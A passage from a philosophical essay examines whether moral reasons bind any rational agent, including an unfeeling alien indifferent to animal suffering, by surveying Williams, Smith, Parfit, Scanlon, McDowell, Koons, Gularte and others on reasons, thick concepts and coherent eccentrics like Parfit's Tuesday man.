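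McDowell's position is also a problem for anyone who hopes that intelligence is enough for moral understanding. In *Moral Requirements Are Still Not Rational Requirements*, Noordhof (1999) explains that McDowell compares virtue to a perceptual capacity and does not count lacking it as a failure of rationality. The alien may lack this capacity. Noordhof suggests two ways to describe such a case. One is that moral reasons do not hold for the alien at all, which gives up the binding claim. The other is that they are still reasons, because an ideal knower would recognise them, but the alien can miss them without being irrational. This second option keeps something close to the binding claim but gives up the grasp claim, at least for agents that are rational only in the thin sense.

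### Scanlon and Parfit: reasons as basic facts

Scanlon and Derek Parfit deny that claims about reasons are claims about what an agent's deliberation would lead to. Parfit wrote, "Reasons for acting, I believe, are all external" (quoted in Lillehammer (2002), *Moral Realism, Normative Reasons, and Rational Intelligibility*). On Parfit's view, we have a reason to pursue an aim when the facts make it worth achieving. The animals' agony would then be a reason for the alien to stop, even if nothing could ever bring it to see this.

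Williams anticipated a reply of this kind, that every rational agent may be disposed to do what it believes it has reason to do, so the alien would stop as soon as it believed the external claim. He objected that this only puts off the problem, because we still need to know *what* the alien would come to believe. If it would believe that rational deliberation would lead it to want to stop, we are back at step 4.

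Scanlon answers that it would believe the agony counts in favour of stopping. He thinks nobody can explain "counts in favour of" in more basic terms. If someone asks how the agony counts in favour of stopping, the only answer is that it provides a reason to stop.

Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, thinks we can plainly say more about how a reason counts in favour of something. Suppose a friend says you should believe that the Earth is flat because he will pay you a million dollars if you do. If you ask how the money counts in favour of the belief, he will say that it makes having the belief desirable. If he instead points out that the horizon looks flat, and you ask the same question, he will say that things are generally the way they look, so the look of the horizon supports the belief's truth. These explanations differ, and neither just repeats that there is a reason. Smith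 concludes that reasons for action depend on what is desirable, which itself needs explaining.

Scanlon could answer that the alien will ask why it should care about what is desirable, and that Smith will then have to use the idea of a reason after all. Smith's best response is to explain desirability without mentioning reasons, which he has spent much of his career trying to do.

Scanlon also replied to the case of the cruel husband. Williams is willing to call the man inconsiderate and brutal, and Scanlon took this to mean that the man has a deficiency, because he isn't moved by considerations that ought to move him. If failing to see his wife's unhappiness as a reason is a deficiency in him, her unhappiness must be a reason for him. This is a serious objection to Williams, because "inconsiderate" does seem to mean something like this. But Williams can say that the man is deficient as a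 husband, or by the standards of people who care about kindness, without being deficient as a reasoner. The words also fit the alien less well than the man, who has presumably lived among people who expect consideration and understands what they expect.

### Smith's attempt to keep both

Michael Smith agrees with Williams that reasons are connected with motives, but wants moral reasons to hold for everyone. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposed a definition, which Noordhof quotes and which comes to this:

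> There is a normative reason for S to do X in circumstances C if and only if S would desire to do X in C if S were fully rational.

A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and deliberates correctly. Williams could accept much of this. But if what an agent would desire if fully rational depended on the desires that agent started with, an alien and a human could have different reasons. Smith therefore claimed that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

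He explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that he meant every *possible* being, not just every actual one. Suppose everyone who exists wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree only by accident, and possible beings who wanted something else would have different moral facts.

We expect people to do what morality requires. Smith argued that if we are entitled to expect this of every rational agent, the requirement must come from rationality itself, because rationality is all that such agents are sure to have in common. Noordhof replies that the expectation may rest on ordinary knowledge about humans, whose biology and upbringing normally give them certain desires. Some non-human agents might have neither the biology nor the upbringing. I expect my neighbour not to poison my dog, but it is far from clear that I would be entitled to expect this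 of a stranger from another planet.

Smith also needed a reason to think that convergence would happen. In 1994 he hoped it would come from moral argument, in which people test their general principles against their judgments about particular cases and revise both until they fit. He thought that as people became better at critical thinking, their conclusions and desires would grow closer.

Smith now calls this part of the book a failure, and explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both reason superbly, and each considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks roughly that right and wrong depend on principles nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would have to say whose premises are credible. He cannot pick the one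 whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was defining that truth as what ideal reasoners agree on. In 1994 he suggested that bad reasoners are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not define these faults without assuming the answer.

Smith adds that if the book's arguments were the only ones available, they would suggest that moral rationalism is false. And if two human philosophers with similar educations might never agree, it is hard to see why a human and the being at the pump would. (James Lenman's 1999 critique of the convergence claim names the Daleks, the murderous aliens of *Doctor Who*, in its title.)

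### An ideal agent that helps and does not interfere

Smith's later argument starts from what agents are. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host. Agents have the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it, so an *ideal* agent has and exercises these capacities to the highest degree. It also does so robustly, meaning it would still succeed if its desires or surroundings were different.

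In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a 2018 lecture, Smith argues that such an agent must have certain desires. The steps are roughly these:

1. An otherwise ideal agent might want to believe that grass is red. It could not satisfy this desire and also know what colour grass is. So an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge.
2. Its present desires could also interfere with its future capacities. So it must want not to interfere with its later self, and to help develop and maintain the capacities that its later self will need.
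3. Other agents can damage its capacities much as its earlier self can. Its capacities are most robust if the agents around it are also ideal and want to help everyone and interfere with no one.
4. So every ideal agent wants to help all agents have these capacities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
5. What an agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want it to do. So every rational agent has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever it happens to want.

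Smith says explicitly that the standards of reason apply to every possible rational agent, including extraterrestrials, and that the standards of morality apply to every rational agent that can understand how its conduct affects others. He allows that an extraterrestrial might need very different psychological tricks to live up to these standards. A human tempted by unhealthy food might resist by picturing his mother's disappointed face, but a creature that never had a mother could not do this. Humans might struggle to understand its methods of self-control, but it would have the same reasons to help and not to interfere.

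The weak point is the move from oneself to others in steps 3 and 4. If I damage my later self, I damage the agent whose capacities are supposed to be robust, but I may be able to damage you without damaging my own capacities. The alien could want helpful neighbours because they would make it safer, without seeing why it should be helpful itself. Smith answers that an ideal agent, by definition, lives among other ideal agents. But the alien can ask, like Enoch's shmagent, why it should measure itself by that standard.

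Smith considers an alternative view, on which an ideal agent might succeed because it dominates everyone else or lives in isolation. He replies that this success would be fragile, since the agent's rivals could have been stronger or closer. That is true, but an alien worried about stronger rivals might sensibly conclude that it needs better defences. Smith says he has not shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one, and he defers that argument.

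He had found a similar gap in an argument that he set out for illustration, without endorsing it, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*. That argument is about self-governing agents, who know what their ideal counterparts would want and bring it about. It moves from the first of these claims to the second:

For every agent with the capacity for self-government, there is a possible world in which that agent governs itself. For any two agents with that capacity, there is a possible world in which both govern themselves.

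The second claim does not follow. Smith imagines an agent whose only intrinsic desire is to interfere with another agent's self-government. The agent and its victim can each succeed in some possible world, but not in the same one. An argument that all agents must want to help each other has to rule out such an agent without simply assuming that all agents can succeed together.

If Smith's later argument works, it may do more for the animals near the pump than Gewirth's did. Smith counts kangaroos, sharks and perhaps some insects as agents because they have desires and simple beliefs about how to satisfy them, although he thinks they have no normative reasons. The alien would then have a reason not to interfere with the animals if they want anything at all, and they presumably want the agony to stop. But the agony would count against the pump only because it thwarts what the animals want,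 which isn't quite the reason the visitor had in mind.

The argument also leaves open how much the agony counts. Smith admits that the content and weight of these reasons remain extremely vague, and suggests that social rules or further moral argument could make them more precise. An alien with its own social rules might give the animals very little weight, and it isn't clear that Smith could show that it was mistaken.

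### Lillehammer: whose responses count?

Hallvard Lillehammer thinks that common sense includes two beliefs about reasons that are in tension. The first, which he calls the *realist condition*, is that some things are reasons because of what they are, so that the cruelty of slaughtering animals, for example, is a reason not to eat meat whatever anyone feels about it. The second, the *rational intelligibility condition*, is that sound reasoning must have something to do with reasons. People find it hard to understand how anyone could reason well and end up devoting a lifetime to counting blades of grass on geometrically shaped lawns.

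Moral reasons are supposed to be inescapable, which is hard to combine with the view that reasons lie in the options alone. If they do, Lillehammer asks, why should sound reasoning lead anyone to them? There may be facts about distant galaxies that good reasoning could never discover, but people who ignore astronomy need not be at fault. If an alien reasoned flawlessly and still missed moral reasons, it is unclear in what sense it would have failed *on its own terms*. It could dismiss a moral reason as easily as a club's rule about wearing ties.

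A realist like Parfit can reply that every explanation stops somewhere, and that being a good reasoner takes luck on any view, since nobody chooses the mind or upbringing they start with. Lillehammer grants this, but thinks realism needs extra luck, because the results of good reasoning must also happen to match reasons that exist independently of them. I think this is a serious problem for the grasp claim. It is less serious for the binding claim, because a realist can deny that agents have a reason only if they would recognise neglecting it as a failure.

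Lillehammer proposes that reasons depend on how agents would respond if they reasoned soundly in favourable conditions. He argues that this preserves most of what realists want. Someone choosing between a joke and an insult thinks about which will give pleasure, not about her own fitness to judge. Similarly, agents who reason well would treat an act's cruelty itself as a reason. The view also allows people to have reasons they cannot currently see. A stubborn child has a reason to brush his teeth, even if no deliberation he is capable of would reveal it, because the reason depends on how he or others would respond in better conditions. Williams's view has more trouble with this case because it starts from the child's current motives.

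Lillehammer says that reasons are universal among agents who share a given capacity for practical reasoning. In a note, he restricts his argument to human beings, assumes that they share such a capacity, and sets aside the "murky question" of whether there is only one. This is reasonable for his purposes, but the alien case depends on whether the alien shares our capacity. If the alien at the pump does, its indifference may be a mistake that it would correct in better conditions. If its capacity is different, its reasons may depend on how its own kind would respond. A human running the pump would then have a reason to stop, while an alien in the same circumstances might have none. In that case, moral reasons would not bind every intelligent being.

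Someone could insist that human responses settle what everyone has reason to do, but the alien could ask why its own responses don't. Requiring all possible reasoners to agree would favour neither species, but Smith could not establish in 1994 that they would converge. Parfit and Scanlon avoid the question of whose responses count because they do not make reasons depend on anyone's responses. They must then allow that the alien could reason indefinitely, and well by every standard it can recognise, without ever discovering that it ought to turn off the pump.

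## Arguments over whether understanding a value takes feeling

If Hume was right that a being without feelings could not understand moral distinctions, the grasp claim is false. Such a being could study morality indefinitely without understanding why agony is a reason against doing anything.

The best-known modern argument for this kind of view comes from McDowell, who treats virtue as a sensitivity to what a situation requires. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he asks whether someone wholly outside the concern behind a moral word could even learn when to apply it.

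### Could an outsider learn to use "cruel"?

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and do not state facts. As he describes the view, calling an act cruel involves noticing a feature that the act has regardless of how anyone feels about it and, separately, having a negative attitude towards that feature. An outsider could then ignore the attitude and still learn to spot the feature and apply "cruel" to new cases as reliably as anyone else, which McDowell doubts is possible.

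In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's examples of what is and isn't cruel. Someone might be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt, or forgetting a friend when sending out party invitations. A spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into a patient's lower back to collect fluid, hurts but is not cruel.

Suppose an alien with no concern for others tries to work out which acts are cruel. Its first guess is that cruel acts cause physical pain. That correctly includes the dog case, but it also wrongly includes the spinal tap and leaves out the party. So the alien counts hurt feelings as pain and makes an exception for acts that benefit the victim. This excludes the spinal tap, but it makes turning down a marriage proposal always cruel, however gently one does it. The alien could also exempt acts done for a good enough reason, but then it needs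 to know which reasons are good enough, and that is a moral question.

Further details can also reverse the answer. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. But if someone has also just hurt her feelings, sharing might be kinder.

Cruel acts have something in common, but only someone who uses the concept of cruelty can see what it is. Philosophers call this feature of moral concepts *shapelessness*. McDowell accepts that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. But he argues that a list of cruel acts, described without moral words, might look random, and nobody could use it to tell which other acts are cruel.

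McDowell says that an outsider need not share a community's admiration for a virtue to apply its word for that virtue. He doubts only that she could do so without even trying to make sense of the admiration. Williams agreed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought that an anthropologist studying a community's idea of chastity must imaginatively grasp its point, though she can reject it. But the anthropologist has felt shame and loyalty herself, and can start from those. It is much less clear that an alien could imagine a concern unlike anything it had ever felt.

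It is also unclear whether moral concepts are shapeless. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that they are, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that the things a word applies to can share a pattern that isn't part of the word's meaning. People talked about water long before anyone discovered that it was H2O. Similarly, an alien much better than humans at finding patterns might discover what cruel acts have in common.

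Frank Jackson and colleagues object that children learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so there must be a pattern for them to pick up. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection. McDowell could reply that children do pick up a pattern but need their own concerns to see it.

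Moral concepts could be shapeless without anyone needing feelings to apply them. Väyrynen argues that many other concepts are also hard to define from outside, including "painful" and some concepts in biology. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, similarly argues that many kinds of machine might have beliefs, and that their states might have nothing in common except being beliefs. Yet nobody thinks it takes a special emotion to apply the word "belief". Koons concludes that shapelessness shows only that people need the concept of cruelty to recognize cruelty.

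Koons adds that some people can apply moral concepts without sharing the concern behind them. Robert Harris, a thrill killer, knew that what he did was wrong and did not care. Michael Stocker, whom Koons quotes, thinks that successful con artists and interrogators can know about values without having the relevant emotions. These cases are good evidence against the view that only people who care can use moral words correctly, but they are weaker evidence about the alien, because all these people grew up among humans and had presumably felt pain and fear. The cases also demonstrate mostly predictive grasp. Koons claims only that such people can follow moral concepts, and he agrees with McDowell that being a moral agent requires certain emotional responses.

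### Koons's Martians

Koons also asks what would follow if some beings couldn't understand each other's moral concepts. He imagines Martians with a moral concept, Φ, that no human can grasp. Now and then a human does something Φ, and all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. Humans can see no pattern in the acts that cause this. Suppose a Martian warns a human that he is about to do something Φ, and he replies that he has no obligation to avoid it because he doesn't understand it. He would clearly be behaving badly, because he ought to defer to someone who can apply the concept.

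But I can defer so easily here because I already understand why a mass suicide is bad, and I only need the Martian to tell me which acts will cause one. The being at the pump is not in this position. It can believe the visitor who says that running the pump is cruel, but if it sees nothing wrong with cruelty, that won't help it see why it should stop.

In Koons's harder case, a Martian tells a human that he ought to kill his mother, and cites another concept that humans can't follow. The human refuses because it would be cruel, which means nothing to the Martian. He can hardly defer this time. Koons thinks that they can still argue, because the human can take the Martian's word that the concept applies and dispute whether that is a sufficient reason to kill anyone. He could point out that his mother does not want to die, or say that the Martians should give up a concept that demands such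 things. Koons sets out the ways the argument might end:

| Outcome | Is there a fact about what the human ought to do? | Koons's comment |
|---|---|---|
| One side convinces the other | The two sides now agree | No problem remains |
| Neither is convinced, and the Martians are wrong but justified | Yes | They resemble creatures who can conceive only of Euclidean geometry in a universe that is not Euclidean |
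| Neither is convinced, and the Martians are wrong and unjustified | Yes | They resemble people who insist that the Earth is flat |
| Neither is convinced | No | This would be bad for moral realism, but nothing in the story leads to it |

Koons supports his comment on the last row by imagining blind creatures that find their way by echoes. A human sees a woman blush and says she is embarrassed. The creatures detect no change in her and he cannot convince them, but she is still blushing. Similarly, the number of neutrinos in the universe is either odd or even, though nobody may ever know which. Koons concludes that a being that fails to grasp a moral truth is still bound by it. He also thinks such failures might not last, because the Martians and humans could come to know each other better, or a third species that understood both could settle their disputes.

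This is a good argument against concluding that an alien lacks a moral reason just because it can't understand that reason, but it doesn't show that the alien has the reason. The comparison with blushing also makes the human position look stronger than it is. The blind creatures could build a light sensor, or measure the warmth of the woman's cheeks, and find out that the human was right. If cruelty is shapeless, nobody can build a cruelty sensor for the Martians, and the Martians can't build a sensor for their concept either. We would expect this if each species' feelings helped to make acts right or wrong, rather than just helping the species detect which acts are right or wrong. Koons acknowledges this possibility in a note and says he argues against it elsewhere.

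Another of his examples, borrowed from Gopal Sreenivasan, raises a different problem for the grasp claim. Sreenivasan imagines a tribe that believes in its own superiority and expresses this with the word "plonk". By definition, a plonk person's interests count for no more than an animal's. A visitor can learn to use "plonk" fluently by learning how the tribe's pride guides its use, though she thinks that nobody's interests count for so little. The being at the pump might treat "cruel" the same way. It might understand the word perfectly and know all about the pity that guides its use, but think that humans are wrong to object to the acts it describes. So even if every rational agent could master human moral concepts, some might still not see moral reasons *as* reasons.

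### Raz on local concepts

Joseph Raz was more hopeful about explaining values to outsiders. He thought that some value concepts are local, because mastering them takes experiences or practices that not everyone has, but that others can come to understand the values themselves. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, he defended the belief that values are universal, though he thought universal values can change. In his Tanner Lectures, he argued that standards binding only the members of one community get their validity from universal principles that do not depend on any society.

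In an imagined fishing village, returning crews leave part of their catch on the doorstep of any family that has lost someone at sea. The villagers have a word for doing this well, which covers what fish to leave, when to leave it, and whether to knock. A newcomer will get it wrong for years, but a villager can explain in ten minutes why it matters, because the newcomer already knows about grief and wanting others to remember the dead.

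Raz also separated respecting a value from engaging with it, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Value, Respect, and Attachment* explains. Everyone has to respect what is valuable, but nobody has to take part in all of it. The newcomer must not steal the fish, but she doesn't have to leave any herself. It seems reasonable to ask the same of an alien. Wrecking human friendships could be wrong for an alien even if it had no use for friends.

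The villager's explanation works because it starts from something the newcomer cares about. To an alien that had never lost anyone, he might talk about losing a favourite machine. If the alien had never been attached to anything, he would have to say something more general, perhaps that the families suffer less when they know others remember. The alien would then ask why their suffering matters, as the being at the pump does. Raz's account helps explain how values can pass between cultures, and perhaps between species that share some concerns, but it helps less with a mind that has no concern for the explanation to start from.

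### Can anyone fully understand suffering and not mind it?

Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that nobody can. More exactly, he claims that if someone fully understands that another person is suffering, and takes any evaluative attitude towards that suffering as such, the attitude can only be one of being against it. Enjoying it and being neutral about it are both impossible. The argument has two premises:

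1. If you represent suffering by way of how it feels, the only attitude you can take towards it, just for what it is, is being against it.
2. You fully understand that someone else is suffering only if you represent their suffering by way of how it feels.

Gularte begins with a person's own suffering. By "suffering" he means an experience that is emotionally unpleasant overall, so people who enjoy some physical pains are not counterexamples. He thinks that valuing an experience for its own sake involves being able to feel good about it while having it. But feeling good about suffering would make the whole experience less unpleasant. Suppose my grief is at −8, and feeling good about it adds 3. I am now at −5, so I am no longer having the experience I was trying to value. Neutral feelings about the grief would also make the experience less unpleasant. Being against it would not, because minding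 how it feels is already part of suffering. Gularte allows that people can value suffering as a means to something else, as a runner might value the misery of training.

Gularte supports the premise about full understanding with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in grey surroundings and finally sees a blue sky. If she goes home and forgets how it looked, she seems to understand blueness less well than she did outside, and to understand it better again if a vivid memory comes back. Gularte concludes that we understand an experience best while we are having it or re-creating it. He adds that fully understanding another person's experience requires representing that particular experience in this way, as readers often do when a biography absorbs them. Re-creating the same *kind* of experience and telling oneself in words that someone else is having it isn't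 enough.

The obvious counterexample is a sadist who enjoys his victim's pain more the more vividly he imagines it. Gularte replies that the sadist's enjoyment distorts what he imagines. If the victim's state is at −8 and the sadist's pleasure lifts his own to −2, he no longer represents how bad it is for her. If he tries to keep the imagined pain separate from the pleasure, Gularte says, then a sealed-off part of his mind understands her suffering, but the sadist himself does not.

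This argument is ingenious, but it sets a very high standard for understanding. A paramedic who stays calm at a crash may feel much less distress than the driver trapped in the car. By Gularte's standard, she does not fully understand what the driver is going through. Gularte can reply that she understands it well enough for her work, since he says that most purposes need less than full understanding. But the sadist can also say that he understands his victim's pain well enough for his purposes. He might have imagined the pain with perfect accuracy for a minute, hated it, and then gone back to imagining a milder version that he could enjoy. It seems wrong to say that this man doesn't know what he is doing to her.

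The premise about one's own suffering is open to doubt too. Brady's *Suffering as Experiential* proposes that suffering can be intrinsically valuable as well as useful, partly because some forms of it can be virtuous motives. Remorse might be an example. A man who has betrayed his brother may think he ought to feel terrible and may not want the feeling to go away. Gularte could answer that the man values something about his remorse, such as its honesty, but not its unpleasantness.

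To conclude from this that suffering *is* bad, Gularte needs the further principle that a state of affairs is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be disposed to be against it. He says he offers no serious argument for this principle. Some philosophers would reject his conclusion anyway. Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, draws on Nietzsche to argue against realism about the value of suffering.

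If the being at the pump cannot suffer, Gularte's argument suggests that it will never fully understand the animals' agony, because it has nothing to re-create it from. That would count against the grasp claim. Gularte does give a reason for an agent to care about this failure. People who hold opinions are committed to knowing what those opinions are about, which is why we think less of a critic who reviews a film he hasn't seen. But an alien that accepted this could stop having opinions about agony. The argument applies only to those who take some attitude towards suffering, so a being with none could leave the pump running without breaking that commitment.

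### Marshall: compassion as a way of perceiving

Colin Marshall defends a related view in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018). He argues that compassion is how we perceive other creatures' pains, pleasures and desires. One epistemic good, which he calls *being in touch* with something, is experiencing it in a way that reveals what it is like in itself. Someone can learn that a box is square by reading about it, but she is in touch with its shape when she runs her hands along its sides. Pain feels bad and moves the creature that has it to try to make it stop. So an experience that reveals another's pain must also feel bad and move the person having it to try to stop that pain, as compassion does.

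On Marshall's view, a callous person lacks contact with someone else's pain even if they know every fact about it, much as someone who has only read about the box lacks contact with its shape. This view is easier to believe than Gularte's claim that the sadist doesn't fully understand. It also explains why callous people can seem well informed and yet miss something.

But the alien can ask why it should want to be in touch with pain. Many people value contact with reality for its own sake, and would feel cheated if they learned that their friends were convincing holograms. A curious alien might feel the same way and want to know the animals' agony as it really is. If it did, and could feel compassion, Marshall's argument would give it a reason to feel compassion for them. An alien that wanted only accurate measurements would already have them. An alien that could not feel anything bad could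 not be in touch with pain even if it wanted to be.

### Understanding without sympathy

A sceptic will say that Gularte and Marshall both confuse understanding pain with sharing it. Taking the sufferer's perspective can reveal what caused the pain, how intense it is, how long it will last and what they would give up to end it. It's hard to name a further fact that sympathy adds.

A man is in hospital with a kidney stone. His sister, sitting beside him, winces every time he does. His doctor was born unable to feel physical pain, but she has treated hundreds of these patients and notices when they play it down. If someone asks why this man should get morphine before the patient in the next bed, the doctor says that his pain is worse. She may well be a better judge of his pain than his sister is, and it would be strange to say that she does not understand the reason she has just given. But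 she has presumably been frightened and heartbroken in her life, so she knows what it is to want something to stop.

Suppose a woman wakes up one day unable to feel anything, good or bad. She can't die, and she knows she will never recover. She still knows that other people enjoy things and suffer. One might think she would spend her time helping them, because she has no interests of her own left and nothing else would seem worth doing. If so, a being that has lost all emotion could still see a reason to help.

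She might also find that nothing seems worth doing, and stay in bed. If she does help, she may be relying on judgments she formed when she could still feel. The story gives some support to the idea that people can keep their moral understanding after losing their feelings, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a mind that had never felt anything could acquire it. The story also assumes that her understanding of other people survives the change, which Gularte and Marshall would question.

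### How much does it count?

Even if an unfeeling being could see that pain counts against an act, it would also have to see how much it counts. Suppose it can either spare someone a day of severe pain or save her twenty-year friendship, which is about to end over a misunderstanding. Most people would find this choice hard and want to know more about the pain and the friend.

The being could ask people what they would choose. With enough answers, it could work out how many hours of pain people would accept to keep a friend, adjust for age and temperament, and predict human rankings better than any human. (Language models, which learn from what people write, raise the same question.) But it would be copying people's judgments. If everyone it asked thought that the pain of some despised group counted half as much as their own, it would learn to do the same and would have no grounds to object.

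The being could instead use a standard of its own, such as how many of a person's plans each event would ruin. The end of the friendship would ruin dozens, while a day of pain that did no lasting damage would ruin only what she had meant to do that day. By this standard, a day of agony is about as bad as a day spent stuck at an airport. The being would be ranking by its own judgment, but it would have missed most of what is bad about pain. It could add "not being in pain" to the list of plans and give it extra weight, but it would probably have to ask someone who had been in pain how much weight to add.

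Feeling helps less in understanding the loss of the friendship. *How much does suffering matter* discusses a view on which suffering is distress at a threat to something one cares about, which would let us compare the pain and the lost friendship by how distressing they are. But a person can lose something without feeling distress. If her friend had been mocking her behind her back for years and she never found out, she would feel no distress, though most people would say she had lost something important. Re-creating her experience, as Gularte recommends, would not reveal this loss.

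Full understanding also wouldn't settle how to weigh one person's feelings against another's. Gularte thinks a parallel argument probably applies to happiness: anyone who fully understood another's happiness could only be in favour of it. Someone who fully understood a man being tortured and a crowd enjoying it would then be against his agony and in favour of their enjoyment. Most of us think the man's agony matters more however large the crowd is, but we don't learn this by re-creating what everyone feels and adding it up.

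So weighing takes more than feeling, and an unfeeling being might be good at the other parts. Children also get their first weights from other people, who tell them that breaking a promise is worse than breaking a cup. We start to credit them with judgment when they can handle cases nobody has told them about. The being could face a similar test. Suppose it meets a species whose members forget all their friends every winter but remember every pain for life, so it has no human ranking to copy. If it concluded that pain should count for more with them and friendship for less, explained why, and applied the same reasoning to a human with amnesia, it would be doing more than repeating what people had told it.

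A sceptic could say that the being is only extending weights borrowed from humans. For this to distinguish the being from a thoughtful adult, the sceptic has to explain what feeling adds once the borrowed weights are in place. The most plausible answer is that feeling can show that a borrowed weight is wrong. A man who thought his wife made too much fuss about her migraines may change his mind when he has one himself. The being could accept the same correction, but it would have to rely on his report.

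## Imagined individuals: consistent agents with strange aims

A being that has never felt anything may misjudge agony because it lacks that experience. To rule out this explanation, philosophers imagine agents who feel pain, know all the relevant facts and never contradict themselves, but who want something that most people find monstrous or pointless. Sharon Street calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics", shortened here to *coherent eccentrics*.

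When a real person has a very odd aim, we usually suspect that they have a fact wrong or haven't thought it through. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that once someone knows the relevant facts, what they have reason to do and what it is rational for them to do are the same. So philosophers imagine an agent who knows those facts and has consistent aims, one of them strange, and ask whether the agent is making a mistake. If so, the mistake must lie in the strange aim, since ignorance and inconsistency have been ruled out. They stipulate only thin rationality, because stipulating thick rationality would settle the question by definition.

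### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

In the best-known case, the agent's strange aims harm only himself. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a conventional name for a day.

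Parfit was arguing against the view that any desire gives a person a reason to act if it would survive clear thinking and full knowledge of the facts. On that view, someone who still preferred the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would be rational to use a Doomsday Machine to prevent the scratch. A defender could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender is using the word "clearly" to exclude desires already judged irrational. If it is a prediction, it is hard to check, and a complete theory should still determine whether the desire would be irrational if someone had it.

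Parfit thinks the Tuesday man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. People can have reasons to choose the worse pain, such as doing penance or toughening themselves for later. But the Tuesday man can only say that the agony will be on a Tuesday, which Parfit thinks is no reason.

Parfit answers the complaint that this man is too bizarre to judge by comparing him with people more like us. Many of us care more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because the three weeks count for him as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but will not help those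 who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls both men irrational because each draws an arbitrary line.

These examples help less with morality than they seem to. Parfit says that someone with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. The being at the pump ignores every animal equally, however far away the animal lives, so it draws no line like the one at a mile. Parfit also thinks it is irrational to want something worth avoiding. This might apply to someone who wanted the animals to suffer, but we would first have to show that the suffering of other people and animals is worth avoiding for everyone. Parfit leaves open whether reason requires us all to care about the needs of others.

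### What Tuesday is like for him

Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", arguing that he looks irrational partly because the story leaves out so much about his life. Richard Chappell sets out her two ways of completing the story in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Perhaps his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books the agonising operation, and on Tuesday morning he is horrified and tries to cancel it. If he foresees this on Monday, he may pay the surgeon to ignore whatever he says the next day. His earlier and later selves then work against each other, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. We may object to what the Monday self does, but partly because he seems to be hurting someone against their will.

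This is close to what Parfit wrote, since Parfit's man cares about his pain in the normal way while Tuesday lasts. But it is doubtful that he is perfectly consistent. *The Politics of the Self* (Lenman 2009) quotes C. I. Lewis's description of consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted". A man whose preferences change at midnight fails that standard every week, although they may fit together at any given moment.

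In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, has the same preferences all week. Because of some strange evolutionary history, his mind goes through regular cycles, and during periods that happen to fall on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He doesn't mind Tuesday's pain before, during or after it. Street thinks Indy is not so obviously irrational when we imagine him in vivid detail.

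She is right about Indy, but he no longer seems very eccentric. He is like a patient who books an operation for the day when the anaesthetist is in. Chappell makes a similar point by imagining Indy locked in a dungeon with no way to tell the day. Indy might notice that he has stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. He is responding to a difference in how pain feels to him, not to the date.

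Chappell therefore proposes a third version, in which the man's mind works the same way every day and his indifference is to Tuesdays *as Tuesdays*. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as terrible for him as ever. Chappell has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. The machine will make him fully experience the Tuesday suffering, perhaps by first convincing him it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. A man who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays has to choose the intense suffering.

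Chappell thinks either choice is bad for Street's defence. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and just didn't expect to suffer on them. If he picks Tuesday, he is choosing to suffer more just because the pain would fall on a Tuesday, and he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell's version restores the comparison Parfit wanted between two sufferings that differ only in severity and day. It also restores most people's sense that something is wrong with the man. Street's defender might object that the machine has to deceive him, so he isn't fully informed while he suffers. But he is fully informed when he chooses, including about what the deception will feel like. Street can still say that the man makes no mistake by his own standards, but Indy's calm on Tuesdays no longer makes that easier to believe.

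### Caligula

The Tuesday man hurts only himself, so his case tests whether any aim at all can be irrational. Allan Gibbard's Caligula is a more direct test of whether moral reasons bind every intelligent being. Gibbard introduced him in a 1999 response to Korsgaard, *Morality as consistency in living*. This Caligula is an imagined, consistent version of the Roman emperor, and his one basic aim is to make other people suffer. When he steps back from this aim, as Korsgaard says a reflective being must, and asks whether it gives him a reason to act, he decides that it does.

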